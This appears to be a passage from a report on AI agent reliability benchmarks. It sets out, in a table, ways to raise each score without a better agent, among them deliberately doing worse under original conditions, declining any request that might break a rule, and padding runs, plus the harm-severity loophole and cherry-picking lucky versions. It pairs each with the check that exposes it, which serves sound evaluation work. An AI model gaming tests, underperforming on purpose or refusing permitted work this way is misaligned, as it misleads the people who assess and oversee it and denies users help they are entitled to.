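Without an agreed robustness standard, companies largely choose their own tests, and once a pass mark decides whether a product can launch, they have a reason to choose flattering ones. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can optimise for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that a good score could serve to justify a premature launch. Every metric has its own loophole:

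| Metric | How to raise the score without a better agent | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Save the first result and return it on every repeat | Slightly different tasks |
| Similarity of actions, steadiness of costs | Pad every run to the same steps and cost | Cost per completed task |
| Retention ratio | Do worse under the original conditions | Both accuracies |
| Calibration error | State the average accuracy every time | AUROC |
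| AUROC | Add trivially easy and impossible tasks | Results by difficulty |
| Brier score | Choose easier tasks | The score for always stating the average accuracy |
| Rule compliance | Decline any request that might break a rule | Share of requests completed |
| Harm severity | Add trivial violations | Counts at each severity |
| Recovery rate | Inject only faults that a retry can fix | Results by type of fault |

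The loophole in harm severity arises because the score is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with a violation. An agent with one high-severity violation scores 0. If it also commits nine low-severity violations on other tasks, the average severity falls to 0.325 and the score rises to 0.675, although the agent does more harm. The combined safety score doesn't have this loophole, because it falls with every added violation.

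Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new tasks and vary the conditions instead of reusing a fixed set. This would also make it harder for agents to look up the answers online. It would not stop a company from testing many versions and reporting the one that did best by chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the company tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 63%. The company therefore has to test the version it picks on 300 new runs and count those results even if they include failures.
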